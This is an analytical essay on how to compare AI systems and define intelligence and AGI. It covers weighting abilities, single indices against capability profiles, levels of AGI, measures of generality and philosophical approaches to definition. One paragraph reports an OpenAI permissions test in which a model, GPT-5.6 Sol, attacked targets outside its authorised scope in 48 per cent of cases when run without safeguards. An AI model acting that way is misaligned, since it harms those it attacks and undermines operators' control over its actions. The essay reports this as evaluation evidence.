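Most comparisons therefore need a purpose, so that we can judge how much each ability counts. A rough idea may be enough. Suppose system X scores 90 for programming, 60 for writing and 40 for remembering what happened last week, while system Y scores 70 for all three.

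| Weight of programming | Which system ranks higher |
|---|---|
| More than 60% | X, however we divide the rest |
| Between a third and 60% | It depends on the weights of writing and memory |
| Less than a third | Y, however we divide the rest |

A software company that mainly wants code can choose X without working out exactly how much good prose matters. A family doctor who wants an assistant to follow patients for months can choose Y just as easily. Arguing about which system is more intelligent wouldn't help either of them choose.

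The purpose can also change with time. Anna Ivanova, a psychologist quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?*, observes that people regarded knowing many facts as a hallmark of intelligence before they had encyclopedias and the internet. Now they value reasoning about new problems more. Rankings of the same two people made a century apart could therefore put them in opposite orders, and both could be correct.

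### The case for one score

The best argument for a single score is that abilities tend to rise and fall together. Suppose we compare two systems on ten abilities that are unrelated to one another. The chance that one system is better at all ten is only 1 in 512. (One of them must win the first comparison, and it then has to win nine more, each with a chance of one half.)

Suppose each pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5 and scores follow bell curves. The gap between the systems on each ability is then the sum of a part shared across all ten abilities and a separate part of the same typical size. For X to win all ten, the shared part in its favour must exceed the largest separate part in Y's favour. The chance of this is 1 in 11, because the shared part must be the largest of eleven equally variable quantities. Y has the same chance, so one system dominates the other about 18 per cent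 of the time. With correlations of 0.9, the figure is about 61 per cent.

Studies of language models usually find a strong general factor, so a single score will often rank two models in an order few people would dispute. This works best when the models are far apart, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 were. But even when test scores correlate at 0.9, the order of about four in ten pairs of models depends on how the tests are weighted.

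A single score is also easier to communicate. A newspaper can print one number for each of twenty models, but most readers would not study ten numbers for each. A single score is useful for following trends too, because an index such as Epoch's can link models that were never given the same test, while a profile of a model from 2023 would have gaps wherever the tests are newer. Averaging also reduces noise. If ten ability scores each have an independent error of 5 points, their average has an error of about 1.6 points, so a small improvement is easier to detect.

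These reasons support publishing an index more than they support choosing a system by it. By late November 2026 OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz reports, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that the leading models were tied at 62 on one popular index if Anthropic's Fable 5.2 ran below its highest setting. But most of the user reactions he collected for the new Astra were negative. He thinks it can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Two models with the same score could therefore be very different to work with.

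### Levels and profiles

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper from Google DeepMind whose authors include Shane Legg, rates breadth and performance separately. It classifies a system as narrow or general, then places it at one of five levels by comparing it with people. "Emerging" means as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "Virtuoso" require reaching the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. Deep Blue was a narrow Virtuoso under this scheme.

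The paper classed the language models of its time as Emerging AGI and found that no public system had reached the next level, Competent AGI, which is the one that matches most earlier ideas of AGI (Aguilera Briones, 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*). A claim about levels is more informative than a claim that AGI has arrived, because it states how good the system is supposed to be and compared with whom. Placing Astra would require comparing it with skilled adults on a wide range of tasks, which a benchmark score of 72.6 per cent doesn't do by itself.

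A general system only has to reach its level on most tasks, though, so two systems at the same level may have quite different abilities. Suppose there are ten kinds of task and "most" means six. One system could be competent at the first six and another at the last six. Both would be Competent AGI, although they would have only two strengths in common.

A capability profile avoids this by reporting each ability separately, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for the AGI Score. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework that Google DeepMind researchers published in March, takes a similar approach. It identifies ten faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition, and proposes comparing AI systems with people on each (Fortune, 2026). Legg co-wrote it, even though universal intelligence combines everything into one number, and he also helped write *From AGI to ASI*,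 which relies on that number. A single theoretical scale and a practical profile can serve different purposes.

Someone still has to choose which abilities go into a profile and how finely to divide them. A profile also doesn't rank systems, so hurried readers may average the scores anyway, and a company can advertise only its best scores. But a profile gives readers the separate scores, which they can weight themselves and couldn't recover from an average.

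A buyer needs to know about more than a system's abilities. OpenAI tested whether models would exceed their permissions when given difficult or impossible tasks. Without OpenAI's usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked targets outside its authorised scope in 48 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. These are the company's own results on its own test. A hospital might care more about whether a system stays within its permissions than about a few points of reasoning ability, but such behaviour doesn't belong in a measure of intelligence.

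### Generality without intelligence

Two systems can have the same average score and be general to very different degrees. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed plotting how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty. Suppose tasks are spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond. Another solves half of the tasks at every difficulty, perhaps because it can do anything involving language and nothing involving pictures. Both average 50 per cent, but the first is general up to a limit, while the second is a specialist.

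Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, build on this idea and argue that evaluators should replace the concept of intelligence with generality. They think tests of "intelligence" rely on three assumptions: that we want systems with many uses, that a fixed set of tasks can represent ability, and that a real underlying property called intelligence explains success. They keep only the first. In their example, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains the robot for all three sports. Another trains it for only two, assuming they are enough, and it fails at the other. The last looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no single quantity serves all three sports.

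Some of this is persuasive. Scores on ARC-AGI don't closely follow people's preferences in LMArena, where users compare two models' answers, so a test of intelligence may be a poor guide to which model people will like. We can also ask how many tasks a system handles without assuming that one property explains them all. The robot example is weaker evidence because it stipulates that no athletic intelligence exists. One could object that fitness and coordination help in all three sports.

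Replacing the word doesn't remove the choice of weights either. Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks, *Q*. Someone has to choose *Q*, just as someone has to choose Goertzel's weights or Legg and Hutter's reference machine. They then argue, correctly, that an average alone can't distinguish a generalist from a specialist, and offer a second measure that uses the curve. If *ψ*(*h*) is the share of tasks a system solves at difficulty *h*, and *m* is the average difficulty of the tasks it solves, the spread *S* and the generality *Γ* are

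*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *m*)² *ψ*(*h*) d*h*  and  *Γ* = 1/*S*

| System | Average | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 | 50% | 3.2 | 0.31 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty | 50% | 6.5 | 0.15 |
| Solves everything up to difficulty 10 | 100% | 9.1 | 0.11 |

The formula correctly ranks the first system above the second. But it ranks the third last, although that system can do everything the other two can. Its successes are spread over a wider range of difficulty, and the formula treats that as a lack of generality.

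One repair is to measure how much a system's limit varies between kinds of task. The first system's limit is 5 for every kind, and the third's is 10 for every kind, so both have a spread of zero. The second's limit is 10 for half of the kinds and 0 for the others, so its spread, measured as a standard deviation, is 5. Reporting this spread with the average limit would separate how general a system is from how capable it is. It would still require a common scale of difficulty for, say, proofs and jokes, and no one has a convincing way to construct one.

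### The search for a universal definition

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, thinks that one definition can cover both people and machines. Chen wants "intelligent" to mean the same thing in "this AI is more intelligent than that one" and "she is more intelligent than he", and blames the lack of a shared definition for some public confusion, such as when companies release new models that users find less intelligent than the old ones.

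Chen judges the candidate definitions by four criteria from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wrote about replacing vague everyday concepts with exact ones. The new concept should be exact, simple, fruitful for research, and similar enough to the old one to replace it in most uses. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but not similar to the everyday concept. Carnap thought a replacement could only be more or less satisfactory, not simply true or false.

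Chen considers IQ, complex problem solving, maximising rewards, adapting to an environment, learning efficiently and predicting, and prefers prediction. But prediction alone doesn't account for action, so Chen proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future and to benefit from those predictions.

A definition that includes both prediction and benefit covers a lot, but it still leaves open how to weight them. A weather model might forecast rain better than any farmer but do nothing with the forecast, while a farmer predicts less well but always gets the harvest in. The weather model may rank higher if prediction matters more, but the farmer ranks higher if benefit does. Multiplying the two abilities would produce a ranking, but so would adding them, and the rankings could differ.

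Carnap's own example also counts against the search for one definition. Scholars of his time were arguing about what "probability" meant, and he found that they had two concepts in mind: the degree to which evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. He thought no broader concept could cover both, and he made progress by separating them. Intelligence may be similar. How much a system can do and how efficiently it learns are both worth knowing, and there may be no better concept that combines them.

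Aguilera Briones reaches much the same view by auditing definitions of AGI published up to 2025. Aguilera Briones groups the definitions by what counts as an achievement under each, and applies each group to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | AGI |
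| Position on a scale of levels, such as *Levels of AGI* | Not shown |
| A profile of human abilities, such as the AGI Score | Not shown |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills, such as Chollet's definition | Not shown |
| Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is empty | No verdict |

The audit uses evidence from before Astra, and one person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so another auditor might fill in some cells differently. But the main point would still hold: the definitions give different results because they measure different things, so more evidence about the systems won't make the results match.

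The economic definitions show how much these measurements can differ. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the clearest sign of AGI would be a rise in real interest rates, by roughly one percentage point for every point of extra growth that investors expect. Astra had very little effect on those rates. But interest rates reflect what investors expect from AI as a whole, so we could never use them to determine whether Astra was more capable than Claude.

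Aguilera Briones also asks who wrote each definition, who would gain from a positive verdict, and who may check or change it. Contracts and regulations can depend on whether AGI exists, so these questions matter even when the definition is technically sound. A threshold that a company sets for its own product might be reasonable, but an outside body should still apply it.

### Should the concept be dropped?

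Some people think the disagreement shows that the term "AGI" has no useful meaning, and that we should stop asking whether a system has AGI (the last row of the audit). Ivanova recalls a panel on which one speaker said AGI might never happen and another said it already had. IEEE Spectrum says the term may be a convenient name for an aim or a fear, but in most cases should come with "an asterisk, and a benchmark".

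Aguilera Briones compares intelligence with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People use such words both to describe a thing and to praise it, so those who agree on the description can still dispute whether it deserves the praise. This fits the argument about Astra well, because calling a model AGI credits it with something momentous. That is part of why companies want the label and critics want to withhold it.

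One objection to dropping the term "AGI" is that people would soon need another, and substitutes such as "superhuman adaptable intelligence" and "generality" also require someone to choose which tasks count. The term is also still useful as the name of an aim, since people can work towards broadly competent machines without agreeing on when they will have succeeded.

A broad definition is less useful for judging a particular model, and little would be lost without it there. A contract can name the tests that trigger a payment, and a regulator can specify the abilities it is concerned about, such as breaking into computer networks. Huang could have written that Astra, with a harness that preserves its reasoning, learned new games in fewer actions than most people. His readers could then have checked the claim and debated its importance.
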